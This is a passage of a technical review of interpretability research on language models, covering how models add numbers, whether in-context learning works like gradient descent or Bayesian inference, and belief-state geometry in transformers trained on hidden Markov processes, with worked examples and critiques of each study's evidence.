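Most of the new errors behind the nine-point drop in the last row occurred when both numbers were large, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed neurons with long periods. Over a limited range of numbers, a wave with a long period looks much like a heuristic for a range, so the two descriptions are hardest to tell apart in the part that remains unexplained.

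The study also provides evidence about the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Each of Llama's gated MLP neurons computes two weighted sums, passes one through a cut-off function and multiplies the results. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons drew on a different number in each sum, which would let them multiply information about one number by information about the other. On ordinary addition, every neuron drew on both numbers in both sums. Multiplication is therefore plausible in Llama, but these results don't show that it follows the Clock's formulas. GPT-J's neurons aren't gated, so it would need some other way to multiply.

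Waves in a model are not enough to support the helix theory. Fu and colleagues found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in how often each number appears in ordinary text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe couldn't recover a number's last digit from the LSTM's representation better than chance, while the probe on the transformer did well. The patching experiments on GPT-J avoid this problem because they measure effects on the answer. Fu and colleagues also examined how newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 store numbers, but not how they add them.

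Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, extend the heuristic theory but do not test it against the helix. They looked for heuristic neurons in three Llama models and found a set shared by plain sums, Python code and word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This shows the neurons matter in all three formats. But the copied activations came from late layers of a run that had already reached the right answer, so any theory in which these neurons carry the answer predicts the same result.

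Some researchers doubt that a model must use only one method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in a model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) likewise interprets the findings on addition as evidence of several interacting mechanisms rather than a single self-contained one.

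### Adding 36.5 and 58.5

The theories still differ on how a model combines the two numbers. GPT-J's errors of ten don't settle this, because they also fit the account of rough size and last digit. If the rough estimate is too far off, the answer has the right last digit but the wrong tens digit. To distinguish the theories, an experiment has to change the two numbers before the model combines them.

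One possible test uses positions between whole numbers. Suppose a researcher moves GPT-J's representation of 36 half a step forward along the helix, to where 36.5 would be, and moves 59 half a step back, to 58.5. The researcher leaves the part with period 2 unchanged, because it has only two positions, even and odd. On each of the other circles, the angles still add up to the angle for 95. The Clock therefore predicts that GPT-J will give the same answer with the same confidence.

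An addition table has no entry for 6.5 + 8.5. The nearest entries are 6+8, 6+9, 7+8 and 7+9, which support answers ending in 4, 5, 5 and 6. If the model uses such a table, it should shift some support from 95 to 94 and 96.

None of the studies described here tried this. Feucht and colleagues came closest. They changed the circles in layer 18 to match a different whole-number sum, and the model often gave the corresponding answer. They had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original, which suggests that the circles alone may not fully control the answer. They also changed the sum after the model had begun to compute it, so the experiment tests whether the model uses circles for the result, not how it combines the two numbers.

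If GPT-J still answered 95 with the same confidence, that would be strong evidence for the Clock. A less confident answer would be harder to interpret. The neurons might approximate the Clock only at whole numbers, and the model might handle the in-between activations badly because no real prompt produces them.

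## In-context learning as gradient descent or Bayesian inference

Language models learn to add during training, as their weights change. They can also learn a task later from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists several labelled sentences and ends with an unlabelled one, a model can often supply the label, even if it was not trained on that task. The weights stay fixed throughout, so anything the model learns from the examples has to be in its activations.

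On one theory, the activations contain a small model of the task, and the network improves it by gradient descent while reading the prompt. On another, the network does Bayesian inference: it starts with expectations about which tasks are likely and updates them with each example. The gradient-descent theory comes in three versions:

- Some setting of the weights would make a network perform gradient descent on the examples in its input.
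- Networks trained only on such examples end up with weights that do this.
- Language models trained on ordinary text do this.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that evidence for the weaker versions does little to support the claim about language models. A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them, and training only on regression problems is very different from training on text.

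### A gradient step in one layer

The standard test task is linear regression. Each example consists of an input vector x_i and a number y_i, which is the dot product of x_i with a hidden weight vector w. After N examples, the network has to predict the number for a new input, the query x_q.

Gradient descent starts with w = 0 and reduces the loss (1/2N) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)². At w = 0, the gradient is −(1/N) Σ y_i x_i. One step with learning rate η therefore gives w = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction is

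(η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x_q)

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can compute this. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, a function that turns the comparisons between tokens into positive shares that add up to 1. The layer works as follows:

1. Each example is one token, (x_i, y_i). The query token is (x_q, 0).
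2. The layer compares tokens by their x parts only, so example i gets the score x_i·x_q.
3. It multiplies each −y_i by its score, adds up the results and multiplies the total by η/N.
4. It writes this number into the empty place in the query token, and the output step reverses the sign.

With more layers, the network can take more steps.

### What one query can and can't separate

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 3. Least squares picks the w with the smallest total squared error. Ridge regression minimizes that error plus a penalty, here w², which pulls w towards 0.

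| Method | w | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient step, η = 0.1 | 0.1/2 · (2 + 8) = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Least squares | 10/5 = 2 | 6 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | 10/(5 + 1) = 1.67 | 5 |

These predictions are far apart, but the learning rate is adjustable. With η = 0.4, one gradient step also predicts 6, and with η = 1/3 it predicts 5. To tell the methods apart, we have to keep the learning rate fixed and change the examples. If we double them to (2, 4) and (4, 8), least squares still predicts 6, while the gradient step with η = 0.4 predicts 24. A network that takes a gradient step should make the same large error when its inputs are larger than those in training.

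von Oswald and colleagues checked this. They trained one linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs between −1 and 1. They then compared it with a gradient step whose learning rate they had tuned on 10,000 problems. On new problems, the layer and the gradient step had the same average error and almost the same predictions. When the researchers scaled the inputs beyond the training range, both got worse in the same way. The two also stayed together on inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, which the layer had never seen.

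After one rescaling, the trained weights also matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same error. The rescaling doesn't change the layer's output, which depends only on products of its weight matrices. Matching weights are better evidence than matching predictions because the researchers could compare the layer directly with the theory's construction.

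The match is less exact for networks closer to a standard transformer. Two layers that shared the same weights did better than two ordinary gradient steps. They matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step to correct for their varying more in some directions than in others. For five layers with separate weights, the researchers had to fit ten numbers to get a close match, and the match was worse far from the training range. With a softmax, a single attention head could not match a gradient step. Two heads came closer, apparently because their distortions partly cancelled.

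The construction requires each input and its label to be in the same token, but language models don't receive them that way. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step, not two. Its first layer had apparently learned to copy each label into the same token as its input.

### Gradient step or weighted average?

The formula for one gradient step can also describe a method that doesn't learn w. This method adds up the labels of the examples, weighting each by its similarity to the query. In the example, the similarities are 3 and 6, so the sum is 2·3 + 4·6 = 30, and multiplying by η/N = 0.05 gives 1.5. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, although they usually divide by the total similarity instead, which would give 30/9 ≈ 3.3.

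von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this reading but consider it limited, because it comes from looking at a single layer. Several layers can keep correcting a prediction, as repeated gradient steps do. For one layer, however, no choice of examples can separate the readings, because they are the same formula with the brackets in different places. In (Σ y_i x_i)·x_q, the bracket is w, up to a constant. In Σ y_i (x_i·x_q), the bracket is a similarity. A program can run a linear attention layer in either order. With a softmax it must compute the similarities first, because the softmax acts on them.

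This matters for a more recent result. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, replaced regression with classification, which is closer to predicting the next token. Each prompt had 100 labelled points on a sphere, in five classes, and the classes changed from prompt to prompt. They proved that one softmax attention layer can give each class the score

c · (Σ of e^(s·x_i·x_q) over the examples in the class) / (Σ of e^(s·x_i·x_q) over all examples)

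where c and s are constants. They interpret this as a step of kernel gradient descent, which is gradient descent after a non-linear transformation of the inputs, with a learning rate that adapts to the context.

When they trained such a layer and fitted the two constants, its loss and the probability it gave to the right class nearly matched the formula's on each of 512 prompts. Kernel gradient descent with a fixed learning rate was about as accurate, but its confidence matched each prompt's difficulty less closely. In some training runs, the layer instead attended most to the examples furthest from the query and ruled out their labels.

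But the score is also a normalised weighted average of the labels, which is ordinary kernel smoothing and a simpler description of one softmax layer. Dragutinović and colleagues call the division by the total similarity an adaptive learning rate. This rate depends on the query, whereas gradient descent normally finishes learning before it sees the query. They note that this resembles methods that fit no parameters.

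### Ridge regression and Bayes

Von Oswald's group studied simplified layers, but Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, 2022) trained full transformers with up to 16 layers on regression. They first proved that a transformer can implement either gradient descent or ridge regression. The proof left open which one training produces.

When the labels had no noise, a large network's predictions matched those of least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01. A single gradient step and methods based on the nearest examples matched the network much less closely. The inputs had eight dimensions, so with fewer than eight examples many weight vectors fit perfectly. Least squares then takes the shortest one by convention, and the network's predictions agreed with that choice too.

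With noisy labels, the network's predictions followed ridge regression, and the penalty that fitted best changed with the noise. If the hidden weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², the best prediction, which a Bayesian learner would make, is that of ridge regression with penalty σ²/τ². In the example above, a penalty of 1 would be right if the two variances were equal. For every combination of variances that Akyürek and colleagues tried, a penalty of σ²/τ² best described the network.

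This is strong evidence about what the network predicts but weak evidence about how it computes those predictions. Training rewarded small squared errors, and the Bayesian prediction has the smallest expected squared error, so any method that succeeds at the task will come close to it. A network could do so by inverting a matrix or by taking a limited number of gradient steps. With η = 0.1, gradient descent predicts 4.93 after six steps and 5.20 after seven, while ridge regression predicts 5. The Bayesian and gradient-descent theories are therefore sometimes compatible.

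Smaller networks behaved differently. Those with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was not good. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more layers were closest to least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues also probed the networks. They could recover the sum Σ y_i x_i from about the seventh layer and the least-squares weights from about the twelfth. Non-linear probes did better than linear ones, although these quantities are stored linearly in the researchers' own constructions. They call the evidence preliminary. It doesn't favour either gradient descent or ridge regression, because they chose quantities they expected both algorithms to compute. Probes also can't show whether the network uses these quantities.

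### Counting steps: Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deep transformers are too fast for gradient descent. Their alternative is the iterative Newton method. Let S be the sum of x_i x_iᵀ over the examples. Least squares needs the inverse of S, and Newton's method improves an estimate M of that inverse by repeating

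M ← 2M − M·S·M

In the example, S = 1 + 4 = 5, so M should approach 0.2. The prediction is M·(2 + 8)·3 = 30M. If M starts at 0.05, the prediction is 1.5, which matches the prediction after one gradient step with η = 0.1. From there, each gradient step multiplies the remaining error by 0.75, whereas each Newton update squares the relative error (the error divided by the correct answer).

| Newton updates | Gradient steps needed for the same prediction | Prediction |
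| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.10 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.40 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.94 |

With this starting point, gradient descent reaches every prediction that Newton's method makes. The two differ only in how many steps they need, so a test has to measure how fast predictions improve from one layer to the next.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. They then froze it and trained a new output step for each layer to show what that layer would predict. Each layer from the third to the ninth made about as much progress as three Newton updates. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to make the same progress, including hundreds of steps to match some individual layers.

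They then used inputs whose variance was 100 times as large in half of the directions as in the other half. This slows gradient descent badly, and it needed 2,000 steps. The transformer performed like 21 Newton updates, as it had on the easier inputs.

This rules out the theory that each layer of such a network takes one ordinary gradient step, but it doesn't establish that the network uses Newton's method. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can perform k Newton updates with k + 8 layers, but their construction does one update per layer and the trained layers seemed to do three, so training must have found something else. BFGS, a different fast method, also kept pace with the layers. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate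 In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends the existence proofs to logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, but such proofs don't show what trained networks do.

The disagreement with von Oswald's group is also smaller than it first appears. Their deeper networks had already outperformed ordinary gradient descent, and GD++ corrects for curvature. According to Fu and colleagues, Vladymyrov and others later found that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method. Both groups therefore have evidence that deep networks correct for curvature, and part of the remaining disagreement is over whether to call the result gradient descent.

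### Comparing prompts with fine-tuning

All these networks were trained only on lists of examples. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the claim about language models trained on text, but they meant something different by gradient descent. In the regression studies, the network improves a small model inside its activations. Dai and colleagues proposed that examples in a prompt change a language model's behaviour in much the same way as fine-tuning, which is training the language model itself on those examples.

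Dai and colleagues start with attention without the softmax. In such a layer, adding examples to a prompt changes the output from W·q to (W + ΔW)·q, where q comes from the current token and ΔW is a sum with one term per example token. Fine-tuning produces a change of the same form. But adding examples has this effect in any linear attention layer, even one with random weights. ΔW is a gradient step only if its terms contain the errors of some prediction, and Dai and colleagues assume by analogy that they do.

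The case therefore depends on their experiments, which used two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples in a prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same examples in the same order, and compared the results in three ways:

- Predictions: of the cases that the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning, it also got 86% (smaller model) and 89% (larger model) right with examples in the prompt.
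- Attention outputs: the researchers recorded how the prompt and the fine-tuning each changed the output of every attention layer. The average cosine similarity of the two changes was 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about 0 for random changes. (Identical directions would score 1.)
- Attention weights: how the model distributed its attention with examples in the prompt was more similar to the fine-tuned model (0.44 and 0.43) than to the original one (0.34 and 0.36).

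The first result is less impressive given the overall accuracies. On SST2, a set of sentences with positive or negative sentiment, the smaller model was right 70.5% of the time without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. A method that is right 92.7% of the time will naturally get right most of the cases that fine-tuning corrects. The gap of almost 19 points between fine-tuning and in-context learning is evidence that they are not the same procedure.

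### Untrained models as a baseline

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and found a flaw in the measure for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to length 1 before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is z, and adding either of two unrelated random changes, r or r′, doubles its length. After scaling, subtracting the original output gives differences in the directions r − z and r′ − z. Both contain −z, so their cosine similarity is 0.25, higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

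Deutch and colleagues also revised the measure for attention weights to compare the changes in the weights rather than the weights themselves. Under the original measure, two models can score well simply because neither has changed much.

Their most important addition was an untrained baseline, because a model with random weights can't learn from examples in a prompt. They tested two versions. One had entirely random weights, and the other kept only the trained embeddings, which convert between tokens and vectors, and the trained layers that rescale activations.

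| Measure and model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention outputs, trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention outputs, trained embeddings only | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Attention outputs, untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Change in attention weights, trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change in attention weights, trained embeddings only | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
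| Change in attention weights, untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

On attention outputs, the untrained model scored as well as the trained one on every dataset except CB. A score that doesn't depend on learning can't be evidence of what a network learned, and the same problem arose when random networks passed an intervention test. The results for attention weights are less clear, because the trained model scored much higher on SST5 and somewhat higher on Subj. Deutch and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that untrained models have similarity scores at least as good as trained ones.

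They also see a more basic problem. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In fine-tuning, the update to a layer also depends on all the later layers, because the error travels backwards through them. They therefore tried a layer-causal version of gradient descent, in which each layer predicts the next token using the model's final output step and is updated only from the error of that prediction. The table gives averages over six datasets for the trained model.

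| Similarity to in-context learning | Ordinary gradient descent | Layer-causal version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention outputs, with scaling | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| Attention outputs, without scaling | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Attention weights | 0.435 | 0.283 |
| Change in attention weights | 0.267 | 0.336 |

The layer-causal version did better on three of the four measures, including both corrected ones, but the scores were still low. Its updates were also much larger, which may explain some of the improvement. Deutch and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that prompts work like fine-tuning. They didn't look for a small internal model that the language model improves by gradient descent, so their tests don't rule one out.

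### Does the order of the examples matter?

Shen and colleagues argue that in-context learning is not the same algorithm as gradient descent because the two respond differently to the order of the examples. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples before each update, so their order doesn't matter. But when the researchers gave LLaMa-7B the same eight news articles, labelled with their topics, in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied.

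Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can also take the examples one at a time, as it did in the fine-tuning by Dai's group, and then their order matters. Suppose the second label in the earlier example is 5 instead of 4. With η = 0.1, learning from (1, 2) and then (2, 5) gives a prediction of 3.36, and the reverse order gives 3.30. Averaging over both examples gives 1.8 in either order. The objection therefore refutes only versions that average or sum over all the examples at each step, including the construction by von Oswald's group.

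Shen and colleagues also point out that some weight matrices in this construction are almost all zeros, over 99.99% at LLaMa's size, while LLaMa's weights contain far fewer near-zero values. This is weaker evidence, because a model could store the same computation in rotated coordinates, where few entries would be zero. Their argument from the training of GPT-J, another language model, is better. GPT-J's ability to learn from examples stayed about the same for part of training while its weights kept changing, so a theory that requires one particular set of weights can't be right.

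### A test for Bayesian learners

Order is a problem for the Bayesian theory as well. Someone who believes that a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads should ignore the order of past flips. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a related requirement that can be tested without knowing the learner's prior expectations. For exchangeable data, a Bayesian learner must have the martingale property:

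P(next observation is z, given the data so far) = P(k-th future observation is z, given the data so far)

A Bayesian learner's prediction should stay the same, on average, when it simulates more data from its own predictions. Suppose a learner considers every chance of heads equally likely at first and then sees three heads in four flips. By Laplace's rule of succession, it should give the next flip a 4/6, or 2/3, chance of heads. If it simulates that flip, it will get heads 2/3 of the time and then give the following flip a 5/7 chance of heads. It will get tails the other 1/3 of the time and then give the following flip a 4/7 chance of heads. The average is (2/3)·(5/7) + (1/3)·(4/7) = 2/3, the same as before. If the average had gone up, the learner would have become more confident in heads without any evidence.

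Falck and colleagues gave language models a list of observations, had the models continue it many times, and checked whether the continuations drifted more than those of a Bayesian reference model.

| Data | Models | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 coin flips, continued for 25 | Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models | mostly passed, though GPT-4 failed for two of three coins |
| 50 coin flips, continued for 100 | the same | failed more often |
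| 100 numbers from a normal distribution, continued for 50 | all except GPT-4 | all failed clearly except GPT-3.5 |
| 80 patients with a symptom and a disease, continued for 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | both failed |

They also measured how uncertain the models were about the coin. This uncertainty should shrink at a known rate as a learner sees more flips. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the right rate.

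Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian in these models, which are now several generations old. A model that is only approximately Bayesian would also drift over a long continuation, because small errors accumulate. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations, where the models still failed in the experiments with the normal distribution and the patients. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been trained further to follow instructions, which may have made their predictions less consistent.

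The tests refute only Bayesian inference by a learner that assumes the data are exchangeable. A language model learns from text, where order usually matters, and a list of flips may not come from a single coin. A Bayesian learner that allowed for a change of coin, or for a hidden state that changes along the sequence, would expect distant flips to depend less on those it has seen, so it would fail the martingale test while reasoning correctly.

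## Belief states predicted from the source of the data

A Bayesian learner that allows for a changing hidden state must infer, from the symbols so far, which state the source is probably in. Researchers who write the source themselves can calculate the correct answer for every sequence. They can then predict what a network trained on that source should represent, including the shape its activations should form, before they look inside it.

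### Updating a belief

In a hidden Markov process, a source moves among a few hidden states and outputs a symbol at each step. Each symbol has a matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i outputs the symbol and moves to state j. Suppose there are two states and two symbols, with these matrices (slashes separate the rows):

- Symbol 0: (0.6 0.2 / 0.1 0.1)
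- Symbol 1: (0.1 0.1 / 0.2 0.6)

A belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, given the symbols so far. We update it by multiplying it by the matrix for the observed symbol and rescaling the result to add up to 1.

1. We start with the belief (0.5, 0.5) and observe 0. The first entry becomes 0.5·0.6 + 0.5·0.1 = 0.35, and the second becomes 0.5·0.2 + 0.5·0.1 = 0.15.
2. These add up to 0.5, which was the probability of seeing a 0. Dividing by it gives the new belief, (0.7, 0.3).
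3. A second 0 gives (0.45, 0.17), which adds up to 0.62. The belief is now about (0.73, 0.27).

The order of the symbols matters. A 0 followed by a 1 gives (0.34, 0.66), while a 1 followed by a 0 gives (0.66, 0.34).

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Updating on a symbol maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside itself. For some processes, repeating this for all possible sequences produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself.

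### A fractal in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a transformer trained on such a process would contain this pattern. A good predictor has to distinguish pasts that imply the same next symbol but different symbols later on. The belief state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future. Earlier theory implies that an optimal predictor must keep all this information if it is a recurrent network, which carries one internal state forward, but for transformers this was a hypothesis.

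Their main process, Mess3, has three states and the symbols A, B and C. At each step the source stays in its state with a probability of 90% or moves to one of the other two, and then outputs the symbol of the state it has reached with a probability of 85%. The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and it learned only to predict the next symbol. The researchers then recorded its activations for all possible sequences up to the network's limit of ten symbols and fitted a linear map from activations a to beliefs b:

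b ≈ W·a + c

The mapped activations formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. Several controls support this result:

- The fractal emerged gradually during training.
- A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%.
- When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. A linear map therefore can't produce the fractal from just any assignment of beliefs.

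### Beliefs or next-symbol probabilities?

The network might store only the probabilities of the next symbol, which it needs for its output anyway. In the two-state example, if the first state has probability p, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, so anyone who knows this probability can calculate the belief. The same is true of Mess3, so finding its fractal in the network can't show whether the network stores beliefs or only next-symbol probabilities.

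Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, RRXOR, which repeatedly outputs two random bits and then their XOR. An observer who knows the first random bit comes next assigns equal probability to 0 and 1, and so does one who knows the second comes next. Their beliefs differ because only the second observer will be able to predict the symbol after that. RRXOR has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction.

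No single layer represented these beliefs well, but a linear map from all the layers together recovered them. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). If the researchers measured these distances after fitting the map, as their description suggests, the contrast is mostly further evidence that the fit worked. Still, the fit could not have worked if the network had stored only next-symbol probabilities.

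The linear map from all the layers could have worked just because the layers held enough information about recent symbols. The shuffling and cross-validation controls were for Mess3, and using all the layers gives the map several times as many inputs. A transformer also doesn't need to represent the beliefs linearly to predict well. Someone has set the weights of one by hand so that it solves RRXOR perfectly without doing so.

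### Untrained networks

A linear map might recover beliefs even from an untrained network, because random weights also mix the input symbols into a large set of numbers. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested this for Mess3 and two other processes. An ordinary hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states to describe the other two, but a description that uses mathematics from quantum physics or its generalisations needs only a few numbers. The activations of trained transformers and of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, fitted the geometry of the compact description in each case. Randomly initialised networks had high errors.

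*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports a different result for another process, which has four states and six symbols. The two-layer transformers predicted almost as well as an exact Bayesian observer, and a linear probe recovered much of the observer's belief, with an R² of 0.78 to 0.93. But a probe did about as well on an untrained transformer, and better when it was given the last four symbols instead. The table gives the errors as KL divergences, where lower is better.

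| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Differences between the processes may explain the disagreement. Information about an old state fades by at least 35% per step in Abdullah X's process, but by only 15% in Mess3. When beliefs depend mostly on the last few symbols, any network that retains those symbols can pass the test. So whether a good linear fit is evidence of learning depends on the process, and each new process needs its own baseline from an untrained network.

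### Steering the output with a belief

Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested whether the network uses its beliefs. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They changed the network's last activations so that a probe would read a different belief, then checked whether the next-symbol probabilities changed to match. They compared an ordinary linear fit with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with distributed alignment search.

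| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary linear fit | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Linear fit with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary fit read the beliefs best and gave the sharpest picture of the fractal, but edits based on it had almost no effect, so that picture does not show what the network uses. The fit placed over 90% of its weight on one direction in which the activations hardly vary, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. An ordinary fit can gain a little accuracy by greatly amplifying such a direction, and the penalty prevents this. Edits based on the other two methods steered the output as the theory predicts, though the fractals those methods recovered were visibly distorted.

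The successful edits are weaker evidence than they appear. They were made just before the output step, which turns the activations into three logits. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so only two directions in the activations matter there. Copying the coordinates along both directions from another run gives that run's prediction, and a search for two coordinates that do this should succeed in any network that predicts well. Emneby and colleagues have therefore shown that the belief directions found with a penalty roughly coincide with the directions that control the output. The next-symbol theory would also predict this for Mess3.

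RRXOR would allow a better test. A researcher could replace one belief with another that implies the same next symbol and see whether later predictions change. The edit would have to be in an earlier layer, because a transformer's final-layer activations don't feed into later positions. None of the studies described here included this test.

Abdullah X tested a cruder theory, that the network's activations fall into four groups, one for each hidden state. When symbols revealed the state clearly, swapping in activations from a different group changed the predictions by 0.236, compared with 0.009 for swaps within a group. The effect of swapping between groups fell to 0.080 when symbols revealed the state moderately and to 0.003 when they barely revealed it. In the last case, replacing the activations with the average for the right state worked no better than using the average for a wrong one.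 The unaltered network still predicted almost optimally in that case, so it must have done so without four separate groups.

### How attention departs from Bayes

The exact update computes each belief from the one before, whereas attention processes the symbols in parallel and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 handle this mismatch. After attention, the activations formed a different fractal from the one that exact beliefs form. The MLP layer then warped it into nearly that shape.

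To explain the first fractal, they derived a constrained update. It starts with the belief before any symbols and adds a separate correction for each symbol, as if that symbol were the only evidence. In the two-state example, after two 0s:

1. The first state starts at 0.5.
2. The latest 0 on its own would raise this to 0.7, a correction of 0.2.
3. The earlier 0 would have done the same, but the source may have moved since then. Its correction fades to 40%, or 0.08.
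4. The total is 0.78, while the exact belief is 0.73.

The sum is too high because it counts the overlap in the two symbols' evidence twice. When symbols are more informative, the sum can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the Mess3 process of the 2024 experiment, it would give state A a probability of 1.29 after two As in a row.

The formula also predicts the attention weights. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, a symbol's influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step back in the sequence. At x = 0.15, the attention weights fell to about 0.55 of their previous value with each step. When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so a symbol's influence alternates in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so the formula implies that one attention head is not enough. Networks with one head predicted worse in this case, and adding a second head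 fixed this by supplying the negative part.

This is better evidence about the computation than a linear fit, because Piotrowski and colleagues could check several parts of the network against one formula. The match was closest when symbols were moderately informative, but the embeddings at the first two positions pointed opposite to the predicted direction. The researchers also did not work out a formula for the MLP layer's correction.

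Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, describe a similar network without mentioning beliefs. (This is a different Dai from the one who compared prompts with fine-tuning.) They trained a one-layer transformer on a single process with three states. Its output weights almost exactly matched a predictor that applies fixed weights to the last eight symbols and adds up the results. Like the constrained update, this predictor is a sum with one term per symbol. The two descriptions of attention are therefore compatible, but neither is the step-by-step update that defines a belief state.

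### Matching exact posteriors

A network trained on a single process can store that process in its weights. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prevented this by generating a new five-state process for each sequence and describing it at the start of the sequence. They compared the uncertainty of the network's predictions with the exact Bayesian value.

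After training on sequences of 20 steps, a transformer with 2.7 million parameters had an average error of only 0.000075 bits at that length. The error rose to 0.0125 bits over 30 steps and 0.0288 over 50. Agarwal and colleagues consider this smooth increase strong evidence that the network learned a general update rule. But the error over 50 steps is nearly 400 times as large as over 20, whereas an exact rule would work at any length. A version trained without attention in the top two layers was still accurate over 20 steps, with an error of 0.0016 bits, but its error over 50 steps was 1.79 bits, so attention in those layers is clearly important for longer sequences.

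An LSTM failed on this task, with an error of 0.41 bits, even though Riechers and colleagues had found belief geometry in LSTMs. It may have failed because it had to apply a new set of matrices each time, whereas their LSTMs learned a single process.

As with ridge regression in the previous section, close agreement with Bayes shows what the network computes but leaves open how.

### Several hidden states at once

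Realistic data depend on many hidden variables, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes and merged their outputs into one of 432 symbols. A belief about each process has two dimensions. A single belief over all joint states would have 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs have only ten in total.

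The trained transformer used the smaller representation. Eleven dimensions contained 95% of the variance in its activations. The theory predicted ten dimensions for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint one. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly at right angles to one another. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint belief, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

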